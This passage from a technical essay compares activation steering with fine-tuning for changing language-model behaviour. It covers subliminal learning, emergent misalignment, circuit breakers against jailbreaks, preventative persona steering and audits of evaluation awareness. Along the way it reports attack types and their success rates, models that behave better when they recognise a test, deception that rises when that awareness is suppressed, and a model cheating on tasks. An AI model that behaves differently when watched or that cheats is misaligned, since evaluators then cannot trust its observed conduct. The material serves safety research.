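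The extra computation is smaller still. By Wu's figures, the same prompt adds 0.39% to the computation needed to generate each token in a context of 512 tokens, 0.06% at 4,096 and 0.016% at 16,384. A vector adds about 0.0002% at any length. Wu's formulas assume far fewer key and value entries per layer than a model of this size usually has, so a prompt probably adds more than this in long contexts, but a 100-token prompt would still add well under 1%.

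A steering vector takes less computation than a prompt, but the saving is too small to decide between them, especially as contexts grow. The work of setting up each method matters more. A prompt needs no training data and works through any interface, while a vector needs examples, a choice of layer and strength, and access to the model's activations. A developer can merge a LoRA into the weights so that it adds no computation, but this becomes impractical when one model must serve many LoRAs.

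### Quality, tools and long conversations

AxBench's harmonic mean penalizes poor answers, but the benchmark sets no minimum for quality, so a method's best steering strength can still make its answers noticeably less fluent or relevant. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports the effect of setting a minimum for both ratings. At a minimum of 1.0 out of 2, all 50 test concepts still qualified. At 1.7, none qualified for every method and model, and the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most.

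People also use models for much more than short answers about a chosen topic. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested prompting and several standard steering methods on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 8 to 9 billion weights. One task was to obey a simple constraint, such as writing in lowercase or using no commas. For steering, the researchers used a vector made from other prompts that contained the constraint, without stating it to the model in words. Prompting succeeded 90 to 96% of the time, and the best steering method succeeded 28 to 39% of the time. No steering method ever got a model to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", which requires particular words at one point instead of a general tendency throughout.

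Linear probes steered about as well as the difference of means on this task, so the wide gap between them in AxBench doesn't hold for every kind of behavior.

Cai and colleagues also tested the models on tool use, where a model must decide whether to call a software tool, ask for missing information or do neither. In 600 conversations with several turns, the best steering method succeeded slightly more often than prompting on all three models (10.5% against 9.5%, 7.0% against 4.7% and 1.2% against 1.0%), but all of these rates are too low to be useful. When the aim was shorter reasoning, steering with a probe cut the length of the Llama model's reasoning by 23% but lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt cut the length by 30% and lowered accuracy only to 47.2%. The comparison doesn't include RePS or the methods from 2026, so it is unclear how much of their progress on AxBench carries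 over to such tasks.

Steering could work better than prompting in long conversations, because a model tends to drift from an instruction it read many turns ago, while a vector keeps acting on it. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) compares vectors for occupational roles with system prompts over 30 turns. In the late turns, a Qwen model kept to its role better with steering than with the prompt, by 14.6 percentage points after excluding answers that hit the length limit. But a Llama model kept to its role no better with steering than without it, at any of 103 combinations of layer and strength.

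Steering can also do more harm as a conversation grows. Later tokens attend to the keys and values computed from every edited activation, so the effects of the edits can add up. *VERS* (2026) cites work in which editing activations at every token made a model incoherent after a few turns. The paper's method adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times in a typical answer, to stop a reasoning model from repeatedly doubting itself. The effect was as strong at the fiftieth paragraph as at the start, and random vectors of the same length added at the same places did not produce it.

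## When a weight change amounts to a steering vector

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which shifts its activations at each token of a given text. If the shift is the same for every token in every text, adding it to the original model's activations as a steering vector would reproduce the effect of fine-tuning.

### Biases and rank-one changes

Many layers multiply their input x by a matrix W and then add a constant vector c, the bias. Replacing c with c + αv adds αv to the layer's output at every token, which is the steering formula. This is why Li and colleagues could store their truthfulness edit permanently in a model's biases. A bias change can't reproduce a vector added at only a few tokens, because a bias acts on every token.

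The simplest change to W itself has rank one, which means that it is the product of a column b and a row aᵀ:

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a·x)b

The edited layer adds the fixed direction b multiplied by a·x, so the strength depends on the input x. Let b be the politeness vector (3, 2) from the earlier example, and let a be (1, 0). An input of (2, 5) then adds (6, 4), an input of (0.5, 1) adds (1.5, 1), and an input of (0, 4) adds nothing. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which is about image generators, describes a rank-1 LoRA as "a steering vector with an input-dependent weight". A rank-8 LoRA adds the sum of eight such vectors.

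How closely a rank-one change resembles adding a fixed vector depends on how much a·x varies. If a·x is 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 at three tokens, the change is almost the same as adding 2b. If the values are −2, 0 and 8, their average is still 2, but adding 2b at every token would approximate the change poorly.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found an example of the nearly constant case in ordinary training. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model, has no biases in its linear layers and often repeats itself in its written reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Syed trained only the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers to mathematics problems. Of these weights, 888 multiply four entries in the first three layers that barely change from token to token. One of these entries has a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If an entry is always about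 2, changing its column of W by (0.3, 0.1) adds about (0.6, 0.2) at every token, so training these weights had much the same effect as adding a bias.

To test this, Syed trained a version of the edit confined to those four entries, then replaced it with three fixed vectors, one per layer. On 96 problems, the model scored 11.5% without the edit, 42.7% with it and 45.8% with the vectors instead. The model finished its reasoning on 69 problems with the edit and 57 with the vectors, so the vectors did not copy the edit perfectly. The original edit also changed 510 weights elsewhere, which had a larger effect on their own than the 888 did (about 33% against 25%). Syed did not test whether those 510 also act like a vector.

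### GPT-6 Astra's edit

In a much-discussed experiment from November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the same Qwen model's mathematics without using gradients (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a new way of programming networks, in which a language model reasons about weights and rewrites them directly.

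*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit is context-dependent activation steering. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) used Astra's logs to set out the steps.

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version of the same reasoning stuck in a loop.
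2. It ran the eight texts through the model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the productive average from the looping average. Scaled to length 1, this difference of means is the loop direction u.
3. It chose two layers, 15 and 19. In each layer's MLP, every internal unit has an output vector w, and Astra picked the 64 units that wrote most strongly along u on looping text.
4. It replaced each of their output vectors with w − 6(u·w)u.

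The last step multiplies whatever these units write along u by −5. If the 64 units together would have added s along u at some token, they now add −5s, so the edit changes the layer's output by −6su. The direction of this change is fixed, but its strength depends on the input. Syed found that s was 40 to 56% larger on looping text than on reasoning that reached an end, so the edit changes the output more when the model is looping.

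Astra arrived at these settings by trial and error on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Remove the component along u from every unit | 33% |
| Subtract three times the component from every unit | 48% |
| Use a random direction | 12.5% |
| Subtract six times the component from 64 units per layer | 55% |

The second row is close to directional ablation, but it changes only the outputs of two MLPs, so whatever other layers add along u remains.

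According to Zhi Wang and colleagues, a direction from short invented texts works substantially better than one from the model's own long answers. This is plausible because the two invented texts in each pair share the same reasoning and differ almost only in the repetition. Barry's results suggest a smaller advantage. Barry's version of the edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8% with a direction from the model's own answers. On a test of following instructions, the direction from the model's own answers scored slightly higher, at 60.4% compared with 59.7%.

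Once the edit is written as steering, other people can improve it with standard methods. Zhi Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by keeping u fixed and training the vector a, which they call the sensing vector because it determines how strongly to push. Barry instead computed a by linear programming, with constraints that pushed looping tokens away from u and left productive ones almost unchanged. The resulting edit changed 8 units per layer instead of 64 and matched Astra's, which scored 50.9% in Barry's run. Syed added a half-strength gradient edit to Astra's, which raised the score from 52.1% to 62.2%.

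These gains come largely from the model finishing its answers. Before the edit, 93% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit, compared with 33% afterwards. The unedited model already scored 41% in Syed's tests with its reasoning mode off. Astra could not improve a small Gemma model that rarely loops.

Edits that don't use u can also stop the loops. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Its edits worked at the output, making the choice of tokens more random and changing the scores of the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The success of Astra's edit is therefore good evidence that later layers respond to u, but weak evidence that the loops originate there.

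### A preference hidden in numbers

The edits above were deliberate, but Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning, in which fine-tuning installs something close to a steering vector without anyone intending it. For example, a language model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and another copy of the model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explained much of it. Their pipeline has three stages.

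1. The teacher is an ordinary chat model, from the Qwen or Gemma family, with a system prompt that begins "You love cats." It writes sequences of numbers.
2. A filter removes anything connected with the trait. Another language model looks for hidden references, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives.
3. The student is the same chat model without the prompt. It trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences with a rank-8 LoRA and then answers 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

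They computed two vectors from the same prompts. The teacher vector, which measures the effect of the prompt, is the average activation with the cat prompt minus the average with a neutral one. The student vector, which measures the effect of training, is the fine-tuned student's average activation minus the original model's, both with the neutral prompt. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily. For students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher, it stayed at about 0.1.

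Blank and colleagues then added and removed each vector:

| | Adding the vector | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector, while the teacher writes | Students pick up the trait although the teacher has no cat prompt | Nearly all of the effect on students disappears |
| Student vector, while a model answers | The original model shows the trait without training | More than half of the student's trait disappears |

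To remove the student vector from the student's activations, the researchers replaced the component along it with the original model's component on the same text, rather than setting it to zero. For example, if the student vector points along (1, 0), the student's activation is (5, 2) and the original model's is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). This undoes the effect of training along that direction and leaves the rest of the student's activation unchanged.

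In Qwen, adding the student vector didn't fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing it left some of the preference in place. The researchers chose different layers and strengths for different tests, in one case taking a vector from layer 10 and applying it at every layer. Still, they got similar results when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers, and with several other LoRA settings.

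### How numbers can carry a trait

A steering vector usually has effects unrelated to its purpose. Suppose adding (1, 0) makes a model favor cats and, because of how its weights happen to be set, also write the digit 7 slightly more often. The filter removes mentions of cats from the model's output but leaves the extra 7s. A student trained from the same base model can fit this data by learning the same push, which makes it favor cats too. In a different model, the push toward cats might produce extra 3s instead, so the same data would teach it something else. This would explain why subliminal learning seldom works between different models. Steering Qwen with its own vectors made it better at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher, but steering OLMo, an open model from another developer, with its own vectors made it worse at predicting those numbers.

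The account also predicts which traits will pass from teacher to student. If the teacher vector can't make the original model show a trait, learning that vector shouldn't help the student show it either. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the steering effect of the teacher vector correlated at 0.75 with the student's preference after training. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't acquire a preference for any of them. Peacocks were an exception. Their vector steered well, but the preference appeared only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

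When Blank and colleagues replaced the teacher's prompt with a steering vector, students learned the vector even if it was random. When a student was trained on data from a randomly steered teacher, its activations shifted the same way and it predicted the steered text better, but it showed no recognizable trait.

A student could fit the extra 7s in other ways, so something must favor the teacher vector. On the teacher's data, the gradient has a small but consistent component along that vector. Whether training amplifies this component depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, scales the step for each weight separately. In plain gradient descent, which lacks this scaling, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominate the updates. In these experiments, plain gradient descent fitted the data about as well as Adam, but the trait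 didn't appear. Blank and colleagues cite work by Nief and colleagues (2026) in which the trait did appear with plain gradient descent after tuning, but they could not reproduce that result.

The type of fine-tuning matters even more. With full fine-tuning, none of three models acquired the trait beyond its existing preferences. Students of a steered teacher could still learn the teacher's vector this way, but the effect was weaker and less consistent. So the vector is a good description of what a LoRA learned from this data, but a much poorer description of what full fine-tuning learned.

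Other work agrees with Blank about steered teachers but not about prompted ones. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) used a teacher steered by a trained vector, and found that the student acquired the vector itself, in the same layers. A new vector trained on the teacher's data also pointed in nearly the same direction as the original. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students of steered teachers imitate the vector, but students of prompted teachers do not. The result for prompted teachers conflicts with Blank's account of the original effect, which used a prompted teacher. A single vector may approximate some prompts much better than others, as the results for the 16 animals suggest.

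### Narrow training with broad effects

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of a more common pattern, in which a model learns more from fine-tuning than its examples state. For instance, a model trained only to make risky choices might then describe itself as bold. Atticus Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied published cases in which fine-tuned models act on conclusions that no single training example contains, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In many of these cases, the LoRA essentially added a constant vector for a general concept. A vector for risk would affect both choices and self-descriptions, so the model need not have inferred one from the other.

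Emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that narrow harmful training can cause, fits the same explanation. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using only nine rank-1 LoRAs. They computed a direction by taking the difference between the fine-tuned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction greatly reduced misalignment in that model, and also in copies trained with higher-rank LoRAs and on harmful datasets about different subjects. The copies had therefore come to depend on much the same direction.

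The models learned more than the shared direction. Of the nine LoRAs, six contributed to misalignment in general and two mainly to bad answers on the subject of the training data. Like the refusal direction, the shared direction may represent harmful content as well as any disposition to produce it.

Later tests support the link to steering. The insecure-code vectors of Cao and colleagues show that the average shift can be sufficient within one model, but not that different kinds of training share it. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning in models with emergent misalignment, subliminal preferences and hidden triggers. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining. If so, different harmful datasets may converge because they all strengthen something already present. Researchers have found similar directions, called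 persona vectors, for character traits.

### What a fixed vector cannot copy

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors can also reproduce a large portion of the improvement from fully fine-tuning a model to reason. The vector at the last layer mostly made answers more likely to start with words such as "To" and "Step". Like Astra's edit, these vectors seem to bring out an ability the model already had.

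Teaching a model a thousand new facts is different, because each question needs its own answer and a fixed vector adds the same thing for every question. Later layers can turn one vector into different outputs for different texts, but only by using what they already compute. Letting the vector's strength vary with the input helps, but a rank-one change still adds only one direction. Even LoRAs trained for general changes in behavior are often hard to reduce to a steering vector, as most of those from the unsupervised search were.

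Weight changes can also generalize better than steering vectors. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* applies the idea behind the difference of means to weights. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show the opposite, subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, and adds a multiple of the result to the model's weights. For traits such as sycophancy, this often generalized further than activation steering. The weight difference is still a single direction, but in weight space, so the shift it causes in the activations can vary with the input.

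A developer can check how close a fine-tuned model is to a steered one by repeating Blank's tests, which add the average shift to the original model and then undo that shift in the fine-tuned one. Any part of the new behavior that remains in the second test does not depend on that one direction.

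## Whether steering can replace fine-tuning for safety

Developers rely on fine-tuning to make chat models refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and follow safety rules. Some fine-tuning does little more than add a steering vector, so a developer could try adding the vector directly instead of training the model. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats steering as a way of adapting models alongside fine-tuning and lists its advantages. A developer can switch a vector on or off instantly, can often tell which concept it targets, and may avoid the loss of other abilities that fine-tuning sometimes causes. A fix that takes minutes would be useful to a company that discovers a dangerous behavior after release.

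### What a replacement would have to do

To replace fine-tuning for safety, steering would have to work on nearly every input, leave other abilities intact, resist attack, and cover behaviors that nobody listed in advance. Fine-tuning doesn't fully meet these requirements either, so steering only has to match a well-trained model.

Reliability matters more when steering is used for safety than when it is used for style. If a refusal vector fails on 1% of harmful requests and the failures are independent, someone who tries 100 different requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Fixed vectors are far less reliable than that. In standard tests, they had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs. Conditional steering did better on refusal, but the test prompts were fairly easy.

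Steering also tends to disturb other behaviors. Li and colleagues found that even a vector for an unrelated trait can weaken refusals. The problem grows with the number of vectors. A developer who replaced safety training with ten vectors would have to check how steering each behavior affects the other nine. That makes 90 possible side effects, not counting those that arise when the vectors are used together.

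*FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing steering methods often fail to be effective, harmless to general ability and efficient to train all at once. Its method first checks whether a request needs steering and, if so, composes a vector for that request. This is a sensible response to the failures of fixed vectors, but it loses some of their simplicity because the developer has to train and test a small network that produces the vector.

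How well steering resists attack depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who can only type prompts can't remove a vector, and RePS vectors resisted users' attempts to override them better than written instructions did. But anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the vector out.

Storing the edit in the weights makes it harder to omit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested whether such edits survive later training, on two steering targets and five models. The weight changes persisted through routine fine-tuning, but the model's original behavior sometimes returned, especially when the training opposed the steered behavior more strongly. A developer therefore can't confirm that a safeguard still works by checking that the edit is still there. The experiments did not include models that had learned the same behaviors through training alone, so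 they don't show which kind of safeguard lasts longer.

Covering unlisted behaviors is probably the hardest requirement. A difference of means needs examples with and without the behavior, and a developer can't collect examples of a failure that nobody has thought of. Removing a single direction did reduce misalignment in models trained on several different harmful datasets, so a vector can cover more than the examples used to compute it. But researchers had deliberately trained all of those models to misbehave, and the vectors for risk-taking barely transferred from one game to another. Fine-tuning on a wide range of good conduct may also fail to generalize to new situations, but it can change many behaviors at once and make each change depend on the context.

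### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Some of the most promising safety uses of steering take place during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. A language model turns a description of the trait into pairs of instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the persona vector is the difference between its mean activations for the two sets of answers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses such vectors in its comparisons, averages the differences from five pairs of instructions.

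A developer can also use a persona vector as a probe, to score the trait while the model writes or to flag training data. Suppose the answers in a dataset average 4 along the sycophancy vector, while the model's own answers to the same questions average 1. Training on the dataset would probably make the model more sycophantic, and the developer can inspect the answers with the highest scores. A high score doesn't prove that an answer is sycophantic, since such detectors can also react to mere mentions of a behavior.

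A developer who wants to keep the data can instead use preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. A small example shows how this can prevent sycophancy. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the first sets how sycophantic the answer is. That entry starts at 0, but matching the training answers requires a value of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the entry reaches 3. If the developer adds (3, 0) throughout training, the entry is already at 3, so the gradient doesn't push the weights to raise it. When the developer removes the vector, the entry returns to 0. With a weaker vector of (2, 0), fine-tuning would change the weights to make up the remaining 1.

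The alternative is to let the model learn the trait and then subtract (3, 0) whenever anyone uses the model. The subtraction affects every answer, even when the question carried no risk of flattery. Preventative steering is applied only during training. Chen and Arditi (2025) recommended it because it better preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative steering also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned two Qwen models and a Llama model on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination, at steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, fine-tuning raised expression of the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained at strength 3, and how the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety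 test, changed between strengths 0 and 3.

| Model | Trait in the training data | Trait remaining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Llama 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |

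Accuracy on MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths, and the answers stayed coherent. But the vectors only partly prevented the trait. Adding one fixed direction evidently doesn't produce every change that training on such data would, so training still makes the remaining changes in the weights.

The hallucination vector affected refusals much more than it affected hallucination. Most of the improvement in safety came at strengths of 1.25 or less, while expression of the trait was still above 96%. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and that steering counteracted much of this effect. That explanation would fit the very high success rates at a strength of 0. It also means the vector represented something besides hallucination, as vectors often do.

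For sycophancy, the result depended on the safety test. In the larger Qwen model, one score for successful jailbreaks fell from 67% to 61%, but on another test, the share of unsafe requests that the model answered rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that steering had made the model slightly safer. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes could be noise.

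The audit doesn't show whether prevention harms the model less than subtraction does, because Tang and colleagues subtracted vectors only from the original models, which had never been trained on the trait data, and measured only the trait and coherence in those tests. Subtraction kept the trait below 6% and coherence above 89% in every case except hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%.

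*Inoculation Adapters* compares preventative steering with two other ways to control what a model learns from fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompt, so that the prompt elicits the behavior and training changes the weights less. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a concept's direction from the activations during training. All three methods depend on fine-tuning, so they can improve it but can't replace it.

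### Building a target for activations into the weights

A developer can also use fine-tuning to change the activations themselves. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to redirect their activations when they begin to produce harmful text. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still produce the harmful answer if an attack gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers are meant to interrupt the answer itself, whichever attack led to it.

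The training uses two sets of text, harmful answers and ordinary conversations. The harmful answers often appear without the request that led to them, because the request would trigger a refusal and the training needs the activations that come after refusal has failed. For each text, the method compares the original model's activation, h, with the activation of the model in training, h'. The loss to minimize is

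c₁ ReLU(cos(h, h')) on harmful text + c₂ ‖h − h'‖ on ordinary text

The first term pushes h' to a right angle with h. If the original activation on a harmful answer is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with it, which is also the loss, while (4, −3) has a loss of 0. The second term penalizes any change on ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two are equal. The changes are stored in a LoRA, so the finished model needs no edits while it runs. Unlike a steering vector, the LoRA can move each harmful activation differently and leave ordinary ones almost unchanged.

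Zou and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters under ten conditions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded under some of these conditions.

| Attack | Refusal training | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Nonsense suffix | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimizing the input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% |
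| Steering the model away from refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Fine-tuned refusals are fragile too. An attacker who could steer the refusal-trained model's activations got it to comply nine times out of ten.

The gain in safety came with little loss of general ability. The model's score on a test of conversation fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, though its refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. On a Mistral model, circuit breakers lowered the average success rate of attacks to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for adversarial training, which trains a model against known attacks. When Zou and colleagues tried the method on models that call software tools, it cut compliance with harmful requests by more than 80%, even when the attacker forced the model to start by naming a tool.

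Developers need examples of the harm, but they don't need to know the attack in advance. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest in that category, and protection against other harms depended on how similar they were to it. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other harms better than training on cybercrime.

Zou and colleagues also got much of the benefit without changing the model. They trained a linear probe on the same data and stopped any answer in which it flagged a token. Across five of the conditions, the average success rate of attacks on the Llama model fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with the probe and to 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers in this test didn't know about the probe, so it could do much worse against someone trying to evade it.

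The original tests also used only single-turn conversations. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) later broke circuit-breaker models with a modified attack on the input embeddings, and Li, Han and colleagues (2024) broke them using human attackers who spread their requests over several turns. The low rates in the table therefore measure resistance to the attacks tested, and a determined attacker may still get through.

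### Testing a model that doesn't think it is being tested

Steering can also help auditors test a model's safety before release. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users, a problem known as evaluation awareness. An auditor can try to suppress the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behavior gets worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes such experiments in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer simulated conversations.

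For Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic computed the vectors by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on a matched prompt that told the model it was being tested. The auditors then subtracted these vectors at every layer, at strengths of up to a tenth of the length of a typical activation in the middle of the model. The text generally stayed coherent at these strengths.

According to the main finding quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic gave two possible explanations. The model might be more likely to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggested. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognizes misuse.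 In that case it would still make that check with real users, and suppressing evaluation awareness would have removed a safeguard that normally works.

Another possible explanation is that steering weakened refusals as a side effect, which would also make the model cooperate more with misuse. Comparing the vector with others of the same length would help distinguish a change in the model's beliefs from general disruption. When Anthropic suppressed the same kind of representation in Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, deception rose more sharply than in earlier models, but that result needs the same checks.

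It was also unclear whether the edit had changed what the model believed. According to Mowshowitz, steering made Opus 4.6 mention being tested less often, but had less effect on its unstated awareness of being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) later examined this with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, both trained from copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

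They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses and counted a response as aware if any of them described the situation as a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Steering toward awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. In the original audit's transcripts, three of the nine evaluations initially showed noticeable awareness, and on these, stronger suppression steadily reduced both the spoken and the unspoken signs.

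This is fairly good evidence that the edit reached the intended representation. The vector itself may directly cause part of the change, though, because it is added to every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads. In a separate check without steering, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one. But the descriptions often contain false details, and nobody can observe the model's true belief, so a measured awareness of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test a fifth of the time.

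In a newer audit, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used an autoencoder on the model's activations to look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote. In some transcripts, the model represented the situation as a test and behaved well, while in others it represented it as a test of whether it would refuse and complied anyway. Suppressing awareness of being tested could therefore improve behavior in some cases and worsen it in others, and an average could hide both effects. Monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

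By November 2026, evaluation awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to the Mythos 5.2 system card. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

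A small experiment with prompts suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, and the share of attempts in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task, and it doesn't show what would happen if steering removed a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Still, a steering experiment would be especially informative on a model this sensitive to a single sentence.

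Such an experiment is more useful when it finds a change than when it finds none. If suppressing awareness makes a model much more deceptive, the developer has a reason to delay release and investigate, even before finding out why. If nothing changes, the model may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being observed, or the vector may not have suppressed the relevant belief.

### A substitute, a supplement or a research tool

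The case for replacing fine-tuning with steering is strongest when a developer needs a quick, reversible change to a narrow behavior and has good examples of it. The case is much weaker for safety as a whole. Fixed vectors fail on too many inputs, and methods that adapt to each input need training, which removes much of steering's advantage in simplicity.

Most of the evidence favors using steering to supplement fine-tuning. Preventative steering can limit what a model learns from flawed data, and conditional steering or capping activations can add protection while the model runs. If that protection fails, the model still has its safety training.

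Using steering to supplement fine-tuning in a deployed model also raises the question of whether to tell users. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the launch system card for Claude Fable 5 listed steering vectors among the methods Anthropic might use, without notifying users, to make the model less effective at helping people build highly capable AI. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after strong criticism, and that such requests now go visibly to an older model. Users can't easily tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, so a hidden vector can undermine trust even when its purpose is defensible.

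Others see steering mainly as a research tool, and Jørgensen and Hansen expect steering with SAE features to be used mainly this way. Steering can be less reliable in research and auditing than in a safeguard, which has to work on nearly every request. An auditor who tries 100 vectors learns something important even if only one exposes a hidden behavior. Side effects are also easier to accept, because no user depends on the steered model.

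A direct test of whether steering can replace fine-tuning for safety would start with a model that has had no safety training, then steer one copy and fine-tune another with the same data and effort. It would compare the copies on kinds of harm missing from that data, on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and long conversations, and against attackers who know which method they face. Steering would be a credible replacement if it matched fine-tuning on all of these.
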